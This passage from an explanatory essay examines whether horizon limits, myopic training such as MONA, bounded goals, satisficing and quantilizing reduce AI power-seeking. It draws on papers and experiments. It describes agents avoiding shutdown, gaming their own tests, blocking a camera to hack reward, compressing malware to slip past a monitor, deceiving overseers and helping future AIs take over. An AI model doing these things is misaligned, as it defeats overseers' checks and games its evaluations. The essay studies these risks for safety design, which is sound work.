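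Causal conditions describe why the agent acts as it does, such as caring about later reward or learning from the number in a camera's view. Removing one of them may therefore remove the behaviour. If a robot learns nothing from the camera, its reward gives it no reason to put a piece of paper in front of the lens, though it might still do so for some other reason.

Whether an assumption about the world holds depends on the agent's circumstances. Turner and colleagues write that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". For a robot, that depends on its abilities, the wiring and the building. If the maker puts the off switch in a locked cupboard, the robot can't reach it but would still rather stay on. The lock stops working if someone leaves the cupboard open or replaces the robot with a model that has an arm. It may be well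 worth fitting, but people have to check it again whenever the robot or its surroundings change.

### Telling causes from conveniences

*Causation and manipulability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) surveys theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". On such a view, an agent's horizon causes shutdown avoidance if changing only the horizon would change how often the agent avoids shutdown. Developers who change the horizon often adjust the rewards too, which can undo the effect.

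Changing a cause can also work on average and fail in a particular case. At the fork, a shorter horizon weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown on average across random goals, but it strengthened that tendency in the robot that stayed on for the sake of the hall. A designer needs to know how the change affects an agent with its actual goal, and an average over random goals doesn't settle that.

Modellers use robustness analysis to look for the causes of a result: they change parts of a model and check whether the result still holds. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish between changing a model's numerical settings, its central assumptions and its whole mathematical framework. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups live on a checkerboard and have preferences about their neighbours. The board divides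 into separate neighbourhoods even if everyone wants only a third of their neighbours to be from their own group. If the same thing happens on larger boards with more people, the result doesn't depend on the original board's size, which was just a convenient choice.

A result that disappears under different assumptions can be more informative than one that persists. Houkes and colleagues describe how AnneMarie Borg and co-workers tried and failed to reproduce, in a different framework, an earlier finding about how scientists share information, then traced the difference to particular assumptions. A modeller can learn from this where the original finding applies, and a designer could use the same method to look for assumptions to change to make an AI system safer.

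The power-seeking models of Turner and colleagues, Tarsney, and Gallow together amount to an informal robustness analysis. They are set up differently, but all three show some tendency to keep options open, so the tendency probably isn't an artefact of discounting or of Markov decision processes. However, all three also treat goals as random or count every permutation of them equally. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober warned that models may agree because of something they share, rather than because of anything in the world. These models share their treatment of goals, which designers try to control, so their agreement is little evidence about agents whose goals people have chosen with care.

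Houkes and colleagues report a consensus that robustness alone does not show that a result is true of the world. Defenders of robustness analysis think it can raise confidence in a result when the central assumptions are reasonably realistic, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the unrealistic ones.

A simple model may show only that something could happen, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. On this reading, a power-seeking theorem describes one way an agent could come to avoid shutdown, and a designer who blocks it may leave others open. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* questions whether simple models show even this much. The usual defence is that credible models do, but the paper argues that this defence faces an unanswered challenge.

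### Guidance without prediction

The design reply can withstand much of this criticism, because a model that predicts badly can still be a good guide to action. The standard equations for predators and prey leave out almost everything about real animals, but they imply that a poison that kills both will raise the ratio of prey to predators. A farmer whose pests have natural enemies therefore has a reason not to spray indiscriminately, even if the equations can't forecast next year's pests. Houkes and colleagues report that Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same principle holds in simulations that follow individual animals.

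*Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) goes further and argues that modellers ought to leave some things out, because too much information hides patterns and many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions.

The horizon may be a lever of this kind. Even if Thorstad is right that the theorems predict little about real systems, a designer could still be right that an agent which gives no weight to next week's rewards won't seek power to get them. That inference doesn't involve counting goals, so it applies to carefully chosen goals as well as random ones, but it doesn't cover power that brings rewards immediately. As with the pesticide, people can also test experimentally whether changing the horizon shifts behavior in the expected direction.

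### Five tests for a lever

A lever is a good basis for a safer design to the extent that it passes five tests:

- someone has a positive argument, ideally a proof, that the altered design is safe;
- designers can really set the variable;
- getting close to the intended setting still helps;
- no other route leads to the same harm;
- the system stays useful.

Breaking an assumption of the shutdown theorem is not, by itself, a positive argument that the danger is gone. The halting example does have a positive argument, because the step limit guarantees that the program stops.

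It is hard to judge how much control developers have over an assumption. They can set any discount rate in the training code, but the danger depends on how far ahead the trained agent plans, which may not match that setting.

Weakening an assumption may not reduce the danger, even if removing it entirely would. In Schelling's model, the board stays segregated when strong preferences for one's own group become mild ones, so a campaign that removed most of that preference might achieve very little. By contrast, each reduction in the discount rate γ helps a little, at least for random goals at the fork. A safety proof that holds only at γ = 0 would be worth much less if the danger returned in full at γ = 0.01.

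Nobody can list every route to a harm, so a designer can conclude only provisionally that removing an assumption removes the danger. For example, the agent that took people's bits within three steps had no off switch to guard, so making it indifferent to shutdown would not have helped. A designer can at least check the routes that other theorems and experiments have already found. Removing an assumption may be worthwhile if it blocks the most likely route, even if others remain, provided that people don't treat the system as safe and relax their other precautions.

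Usefulness has to count as well, because an unplugged vacuum cleaner easily passes the other four tests. How much a lever reduces usefulness depends on the job. A robot that plans one room at a time may clean a small flat as well as any other robot, but it would probably do badly in a hotel, where it has to finish each room before the next guests arrive.

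## Does a short horizon remove the incentive?

Whether a short horizon makes an agent safe depends on how its designers shorten it, because "myopia" refers to at least three different designs. Designers can set the discount factor to zero, so that only the next reward counts. They can count every reward up to the end of an episode (one self-contained run of the task) and none after it. Or they can score only the agent's output, such as a forecast or a piece of text, and not the effects of that output.

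All three designs try to exploit the fact that power takes time to gain and use. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that an agent with a distant goal can accept a temporary loss, for example by behaving well until people deploy it, if the loss brings it power later. A myopic agent has much less time to do this. It is also more likely to give up a kind of power once it has finished using it. Carlsmith thinks myopia might well help, but warns that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. A time span that is safe for one system may therefore be dangerous for a more capable successor.

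### Counting only the next reward

A deceptive agent usually accepts a worse result now to get a better one later, so an agent with γ = 0 seems to have no reason to deceive. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a blog post, examines this idea with an imaginary button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that refuses to press the button is giving up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive agent would, so the designers want an agent that reliably presses it.

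An agent that counts only the current episode may still refuse to press if it knows that the agent in the previous episode reasoned in exactly the same way. If it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refuses, its predecessor almost certainly refused too, and it ends up with 0, which makes refusing look better by 9 points.

The argument works only if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will press, because whether it lost the 10 points is already settled by then. The post therefore suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent never makes such deals with copies of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning comes close, but the post predicts that agents using it would rewrite themselves to reason differently, because they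 would then do better on many problems. One commenter is more hopeful, and argues that common training methods already favour agents that refuse to cooperate with their copies, if those agents meet similar situations in training.

An agent may also be unsure which step it is at. In another version of the game, pressing the button still earns 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p points from pressing, so it does not press if p is above 10 per cent. A real system might be unsure whether it is in training or in use, and behave deceptively in case the deception benefits it immediately.

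An agent's uncertainty about which agent it is has a similar effect. Suppose two agents can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both defect, each loses 1. Now suppose there is an even chance that the game swaps their actions before scoring them. A lone defector can then expect only (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points, so if one agent cooperates, the other does better by cooperating too.

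*Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions a more speculative possibility that it credits to Carlsmith. A myopic AI might believe that it is in a simulation run by someone in the future, which could give it an immediate reason to please them.

These thought experiments involve idealised agents, and most require the agent to reason about itself in an unusual way. They still matter for the design reply, because the agents most likely to reason this way are the advanced ones that designers most want to make safe.

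A more ordinary difficulty is that an agent can pursue any goal myopically, including the goal of never pressing the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that for every possible sequence of actions, there is some myopic goal that fits it, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

The choice of reward can also lengthen a system's effective horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a video recommender like the one YouTube used in 2016. The system picks one video at a time without planning ahead (γ = 0), but its score for each pick is the total time the user spends watching in that session, which depends on what the user does and what the system recommends next. Each time the developers retrain the system on new data, it learns which picks lead to long sessions given its own later picks, so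 it can gradually learn whole sequences of videos that keep people watching. The paper concludes that such a system's effective horizon may be best thought of as the longest horizon in any metric it optimises. That horizon is much longer than γ = 0 would suggest.

### Stopping at the end of an episode

Unless γ is zero, discounting shrinks distant rewards but never removes them. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its value, so a reward of a million points is still worth about 43. With an episode limit of 50 steps, by contrast, rewards count in full through step 50 and not at all after that.

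Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives an example in which no AI could seize control of its reward process for at least six months. An agent that cares only about its reward in a week-long episode would then have no reason to work towards seizing control. It would also be less ambitious in general. Carlsmith contrasts maximising paperclips across all of time and space with a time-limited task, where it seems much easier to get more than 99 per cent of the available score without seeking power destructively.

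But Carlsmith adds that the more people rely on such a limit, the more they need to make sure that it holds. It could fail if the agent can control the clock that measures it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions an AI that finds ways to stop and start its internal clock, an example Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman. If a vacuum cleaner measures a one-minute episode by its own clock and can pause the clock while the motor runs, the episode could last for hours.

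Many episodes end when a particular event happens rather than at a fixed time, as a game of Pac-Man ends when a ghost catches the player. An agent that is still earning reward then has a reason to prevent that event and prolong the episode, much as a far-sighted agent has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The reward for an episode might also arrive long after the episode ends. Redwood Research discusses "fitness-seekers", AIs that aim at whatever their training selects for, such as reward. Some might care only about the reward for their current actions, whenever it arrives. Redwood Research speculates that such an AI might help future AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards. To rule this out, designers would need to limit both which actions the reward is for and when it can arrive.

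### A horizon that moves with the agent

An agent can also run indefinitely but plan only N steps ahead at any time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an early design of this kind. The agent builds a deliberately inaccurate model in which nothing after the next N steps counts, finds the best action in that model, and takes the same action in the real world. At the next step it plans again, and the end of the plan moves one step later.

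Holtman expects an N-step horizon to make the agent easier to oversee, because the agent will never start a plan to develop new capabilities that become useful only after more than N steps. People would also have more room for error when writing the reward function, since a mistake about the far future has no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

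The moving horizon limits these benefits. Suppose the horizon N is 10 steps, the vacuum cleaner earns reward for every step it runs, and someone who will switch it off is 30 steps away. The robot ignores the person for about 20 steps. Then the loss of reward falls within its horizon, and it may still have time to drive under the sofa. The design gives people a head start, which is very useful against an agent that can do little in ten steps, but its value falls to almost nothing as the agent becomes more capable.

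Holtman doesn't offer the design as a complete solution. He argues that no technology will provably remove all the risk, so any potentially powerful agent should have several safety mechanisms in case one fails.

### Ignoring what the output does

An agent with γ = 0 can still have an incentive to influence the world if the effects arrive within a single step. Suppose a system earns a point whenever one of its forecasts comes true, and a bank's customers read the forecasts. If the system predicts that the bank will run out of cash, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the prediction true. The system earns its point within a single step, so setting γ = 0 does not discourage self-fulfilling predictions.

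A developer can try to prevent this by scoring only the output. In training, for example, the developer could compare each forecast with a record of past events, which the forecast could not have changed. The system would then get no reward for influencing people. This argument covers only what training rewards, and a model trained myopically may not itself be myopic.

Self-fulfilling predictions remain possible once people start reading the forecasts. There may be several forecasts that would each come true if the system published them, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it will choose. This is less worrying if the system chooses arbitrarily than if it picks the forecast that serves some further aim.

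It is also hard to define an objective that ignores effects. A developer could estimate the consequences of every possible output in advance and score each output accordingly. The objective would then depend only on the output, but an agent that maximised it would behave just like one that cared about the consequences. Whether an objective ignores effects therefore depends on how the developer arrives at the scores. Under MONA, an overseer may consider the likely consequences of an action when scoring it, but may not wait to see the actual ones.

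### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A vacuum cleaner with γ = 0 would not move a chair to reach the dirt underneath, because moving the chair earns nothing by itself. MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, lets an overseer reward the robot for moving the chair if the overseer expects that to be useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two of the steps are necessary to get the high reward.

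At step i, the agent is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected value of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where the sum continues to the end of the episode. MONA trains it to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Later rewards no longer appear in the formula. Developers can still use a standard training algorithm by cutting each recorded run into one-step pieces, adding the approval to each piece and training on the pieces as separate episodes.

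MONA doesn't require the overseer to recognise a reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money using a computer, which discovers that it can do so by emailing malware to people. A monitor that scans outgoing code catches it. If its developers then use the monitor's verdicts in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn approval only if the overseer thought it was useful, so the agent has no reason to learn the trick, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

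### What the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, which shows an agent's decision, the later states of the world and the rewards as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. They use a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The agent has an incentive to control something in the diagram if and only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to a reward it is maximising.

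In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state also leads to a reward that the agent is maximising. The criterion therefore implies that the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards.

The MONA agent maximises only the immediate reward and the approval. Its action affects both through the state it immediately produces, and no later state or reward affects either. Theorem 3.1 therefore implies that the agent has an incentive to control that state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing after them.

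The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by misleading a human rater about what an action will achieve. The proof assumes no arrow from later events to the approval, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who waits to see the results.

An agent with no incentive to set up a multi-step hack might still do so by accident, because the first step happened to look good on its own, and then be able to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks, but they acknowledge that this possibility prevents a straightforward proof that MONA agents will avoid them.

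A longer horizon usually makes an agent more powerful and better able to hack its reward, but the effect can be irregular, as it was at the fork. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Tests, loans and a camera

The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks that allow multi-step reward hacking. In the first two, the agent is the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, each episode has two steps, and both methods use the same rewards. The methods differ only in whether the reward from the second step also affects what the agent learns about the first step.

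In the programming task, the model reads a problem, writes ten test cases for it, and then writes code to solve it. Another copy of the model scores whether the test cases are valid and correct, but not how well they cover the problem. The code earns a reward for passing the model's own tests, with a small penalty for length. The model can therefore earn a high reward by writing easy tests.

The researchers trained agents with ten random seeds for each method. Agents given ordinary training earned high measured reward but did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

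In one problem, the code had to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, an agent with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and writing code that always returned the same answer.

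The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected its learning. But both methods started from the same instructions, and the agents tried multi-step hacks under both, though only ordinary training reinforced them.

In the loan task, the agent had to accept or reject loan applications. Its decisions came to depend on the applicant's nationality with ordinary training but not with MONA.

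The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera with a box, which keeps the episode going, and then push both boxes into the hole.

The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards would spend up to 100 extra steps to get the second box. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera is worthwhile whenever there is time for it.

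The effect of discounting can be worked out with some made-up distances. Suppose the agent can push one box into the hole at step 5, or block the camera and push the boxes in at steps 12 and 18, and that the episode ends when it has finished. The total value of each plan at the start is then:

| Discount rate γ | One box | Camera blocked, two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
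| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Lowering γ to 0.9 makes the intended plan better than the hack. But to choose that value, the designer would have to know how long the hack takes, and a faster hack would need a lower γ. At γ = 0 the agent has no reason to prefer either plan, or to do the job at all. Approval gives it a reason by rewarding the steps that lead towards the intended result.

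In the experiment, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that always did the task as intended. With this ideal approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As the researchers increased the horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they could find one that gave good performance without reward hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could safely look further ahead. A developer of a real system would not know how long its hacks take, so they would have to guess cautiously.

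The researchers tested whether MONA worked only because the agents never discovered the hack. They started one set of runs with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards, though only in a very simple world.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training didn't produce the hack, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

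### Where the approval comes from

Results are often easier to measure than an overseer's opinion, so developers may want to base approval on them. In a test of this approach on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and its result served as the approval for the agent's first step. The decisions came to depend on nationality again. The agent no longer had a reason to coordinate with its later self, but it could still influence the fixed model.

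Farquhar and colleagues list ways to construct approval in roughly decreasing order of safety. The safest is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. They can instead judge how useful the action will be to the agent without seeing what it does next, which allows more strategies because judging a plan is easier than carrying one out. Using a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, allows even more strategies, but it may predict a high reward without showing that the agent will get it by cheating. In the last option, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and uses the final reward, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

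The camera experiments mostly used an ideal overseer, which a real project would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this overseer with approval learned from data. Heath first checked the data released from the original neural-network runs. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. This confirms the published comparison but is not an independent repeat of the training runs.

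For the new experiments, Heath trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

These runs are too limited to show whether learned approval is safe. They used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task properly or to hack. Still, the result suggests that building a good enough overseer may be harder than shortening the horizon.

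An overseer also has to know enough about an action to judge it. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo, in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, while one who doesn't will be worse at predicting the novel's effects. If overseers reject everything they can't assess, the AI can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

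### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent a reward hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could look at its tests when writing the code and list the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can often detect and prevent such hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and recommend combining MONA with better oversight of individual steps.

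Later work with other training methods suggests that this remaining problem is serious. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned simple grid-based safety tests into text and gave them to language models. Even before further training, the models scored well on the visible reward but worse on a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, because the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they had found safer ones. More precise feedback about which actions had led to the reward didn't solve the problem. The study did not test MONA, but a shorter horizon is unlikely to help against a hack that is rewarded immediately.

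A developer also has to decide what counts as one step, which might be a single reply in a conversation or an afternoon's work. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do something unacceptably dangerous. They say this could severely restrict a system far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that care only about the reward for their current actions. Such AIs generally don't share a goal, and people could satisfy many of them with modest resources. This makes them easier to defend against in the near term than AIs that scheme for long-term power. But Redwood Research thinks they would still pose an enormous risk of people losing control if they became vastly more capable than humans.

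### Good plans that nobody foresees

A MONA agent gives up good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer can't see why they would work. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would probably not have approved of it, so it would have been difficult to train an agent to play it using MONA.

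The loss is smaller when the overseer has good foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval for each action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would then earn. If the approval instead reflects what a human expert would then earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitation learning, which at best matches the person it copies.

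However, these proofs measure success by the reward the designers wrote. In Camera Dropbox, the best policy by that measure is to block the camera and push in both boxes, so approval that perfectly predicted the written reward would lead the agent to hack that reward. MONA is safer there because the approval comes from someone who wants only one box in the hole. The overseer's judgement has to be good enough to guide the agent but also differ from the written reward where that reward is wrong.

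Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitors to catch them all. They expected the case for MONA to grow stronger as systems became more capable, and thought it might then be necessary, though not sufficient.

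## Do bounded goals remove the incentive?

An agent with a bounded goal, such as getting the floor 95 per cent clean, may still do a great deal to make sure it succeeds, even though the goal seems to leave it little use for extra power. Designers can limit how much an agent tries to achieve, how long it has, which part of the world its goal concerns, or how hard it searches for the best plan. A time limit works like a shorter horizon, but the other limits raise new problems because the agent may go to great lengths to be sure of reaching even a modest goal.

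### Ten paperclips by tonight

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least ten paperclips exist tonight and 0 otherwise. If the agent just bends wire into paperclips, it succeeds with probability 0.99, because the wire might run out or someone might switch the machine off. If it first seizes control of the building, it succeeds with probability 0.9999. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore seizes control. Bounding the goal limits how many paperclips the agent tries to make, but the agent still has an incentive to make success more likely.

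Now suppose that seizing control also lowers the agent's utility by 0.02, perhaps because the designers subtract a penalty. Seizing control is then worth 0.9799, so the agent bends wire instead. A risk of failure can have the same effect. If a failed attempt would leave no paperclips at all, a 1 per cent chance of failure is just enough to deter the agent.

| What seizing control involves | Act normally | Seize control |
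|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Penalty of 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.9799 |
| 1 per cent chance of failure | 0.99 | 0.9899 |
| 0.1 per cent chance of failure | 0.99 | 0.9989 |

A penalty this small works because of the cap. If the agent already succeeds with probability p, extra control can add at most 1 − p, which is 0.01 here, so any penalty above 0.01 is enough however powerful the agent becomes. Without a cap, no fixed penalty is always enough. If every paperclip were worth 0.001 and control of the building let the agent make a million more, it would gain 1,000, and a penalty of 0.02 would not deter it.

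The risk of failure is a less dependable deterrent than a fixed penalty, because it shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. But for a penalty to work, designers have to define "seizing control" well enough that the agent can't find a way to do it that the penalty misses. Designers can also make the ordinary method more reliable. If bending wire worked with probability 0.9998, seizing control would raise the chance of success by only 0.0001.

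### Using what the goal leaves out

Limiting a goal's scope might not protect everything outside it. An agent that cares only about its own workshop, for example, might still interfere with the rest of the town. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) shows why, using the model of regions that Thorstad criticises.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible final states have the same utility. It may still want to use the region's resources, such as energy, machinery and technology, elsewhere. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. For example, solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

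Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and one of its best plans leaves enough spare resources to start that lunch. By Theorem 1, at least one best plan then takes resources from the region. By Theorem 2, every best plan does so if those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Theorem 3 extends this result to an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

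In the paper's universe of bits, the agent burns bits for energy and uses that energy to turn 0s into 1s. If the agent gives no weight to the region where people live, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, then under every optimal plan it burns all of the people's bits, or all but one. If the agent gives the people's region some weight, it burns or sets to 1 almost every bit there, whether or not people like the result.

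A cap only partly removes the agent's incentive to take people's resources. Suppose the ten paperclips are in one region and the people are in another. If the agent is certain to get its ten paperclips without the people's resources, it can't do any better by taking them, so the condition for Theorem 2 fails. Theorem 1 still applies, so the agent has no reason either to take the resources or to leave them. If success is uncertain, the people's resources might raise its probability, and the agent again has a reason to take them. The penalty of 0.02 protects the people because it exceeds that gain. Capping the agent's utility, one of the repairs Thorstad suggests, therefore works reliably only if taking the resources also lowers the agent's utility.

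Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent would have reason to take Earth's energy even though space holds far more, because it could take both. It would spare Earth only if stripping the planet took more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible when each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. This argument is strong for an agent that can always use more energy, but weaker for one that needs only ten paperclips. Each further joule adds less to that agent's chance of success, so even a small drawback to collecting more would soon outweigh the benefit.

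### Good enough, by any route

Designers could also leave the goal unchanged and limit how hard the agent optimises for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for such a limit on general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down exactly what they intend, and training doesn't reliably produce a model that pursues the goal they wrote down, so strong optimisation can lead to behaviour nobody intended.

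The oldest proposal is satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1956. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the safe plan of bending wire is good enough, but so is seizing the building. What the agent does depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If it picks at random and knows one way to bend wire and 99 ways to seize the building, it will probably seize the building. A threshold of 0.995 would be worse, because bending wire would no longer qualify.

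A satisficer might also build a second agent that maximises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building a powerful maximiser "a surefire way to satisfice".

Designers might try to rule out plans that score too high as well as too low. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) concerns policies that meet set targets on average instead of maximising. If the target is a success rate of exactly 0.99, bending wire meets it, while seizing the building would exceed it. But an agent could also seize the building and still meet the target by deliberately failing one time in a hundred. The target therefore removes the reason to seize control but doesn't discourage it.

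Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the tendency in the 2021 theorems does not depend on optimal choice. They call a decision rule retargetable if, whenever it leads the agent to one set of outcomes, a swap in its settings would lead the agent to a larger set instead. Usually the settings are the utilities of the outcomes. They show that this holds for seven rules:

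- choosing an option with the highest expected utility;
- choosing at random among the options that tie for the highest;
- choosing an option with the lowest expected utility;
- choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, known as Boltzmann rationality;
- drawing several options at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, with a random choice among all the options that reach the threshold;
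- quantilizing, if the base gives every option the same probability.

A more general theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, the number of shuffles of the utilities that favour the larger set is at least n times the number that favour the smaller.

In one example, Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the two better outcomes and picks between them at random. In two of the six possible orders, dying has a utility of 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, it is equally likely to survive or die, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

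The larger set of options must contain copies of the smaller one for the result to hold. Suppose dying leads to one outcome for certain, while surviving offers a choice between two gambles on the other two outcomes, one at 30 to 70 and the other at 70 to 30. If an agent's goal is to reach either of two particular outcomes, there are three possible goals, one for each pair. Two of them favour dying, because dying guarantees an outcome the agent accepts, while surviving gives it at most a 70% chance of one.

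This result is a reason not to rely on a weaker optimiser, but it doesn't show that a satisficer is as dangerous as a maximiser. In the Pac-Man example, averaging over the six orders gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third under every rule on the list, so the agent survives two times in three, as it would if it picked at random. The theorem also predicts little about goals that are easy to satisfy. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, surviving is strictly better than dying in one arrangement and no better in the other two. Such ties satisfy the theorem without giving the agent any reason to seek power.

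Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player collects items from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for the items. A method that can explore further is more useful, and the same ability makes it more retargetable. It will fetch a key from the first room if the key is worth more than a sword in another room, and leave to fetch the sword if the designers swap the two rewards.

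A rule falls outside the theorem if it depends on something besides expected utility. A rule that always picks the same action is a trivial example. A more useful rule would take into account how likely a person would be to choose each action.

### Sampling from a trusted set

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts from a base, a trusted set of actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base's probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q approaches 0 it behaves like a maximiser limited to the actions in the base.

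If the base takes an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up the results gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base

Suppose one in a million people who set out to make ten paperclips would seize control of the building. A maximiser would certainly do so. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer would do so with probability at most one in ten thousand, even if seizing control ranked above every other plan. The designers need only believe that seizing control is rare in the base, and don't have to define it or penalise it.

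MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, reports that no other strategy that limits harm in this way does better than quantilizing. It also explains why a quantilizer might avoid building a maximiser. Building one is a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer would rarely do it if people in its position rarely would.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably fine, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But the paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and the guarantee depends on how well that question is answered.

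### What the base has to be like

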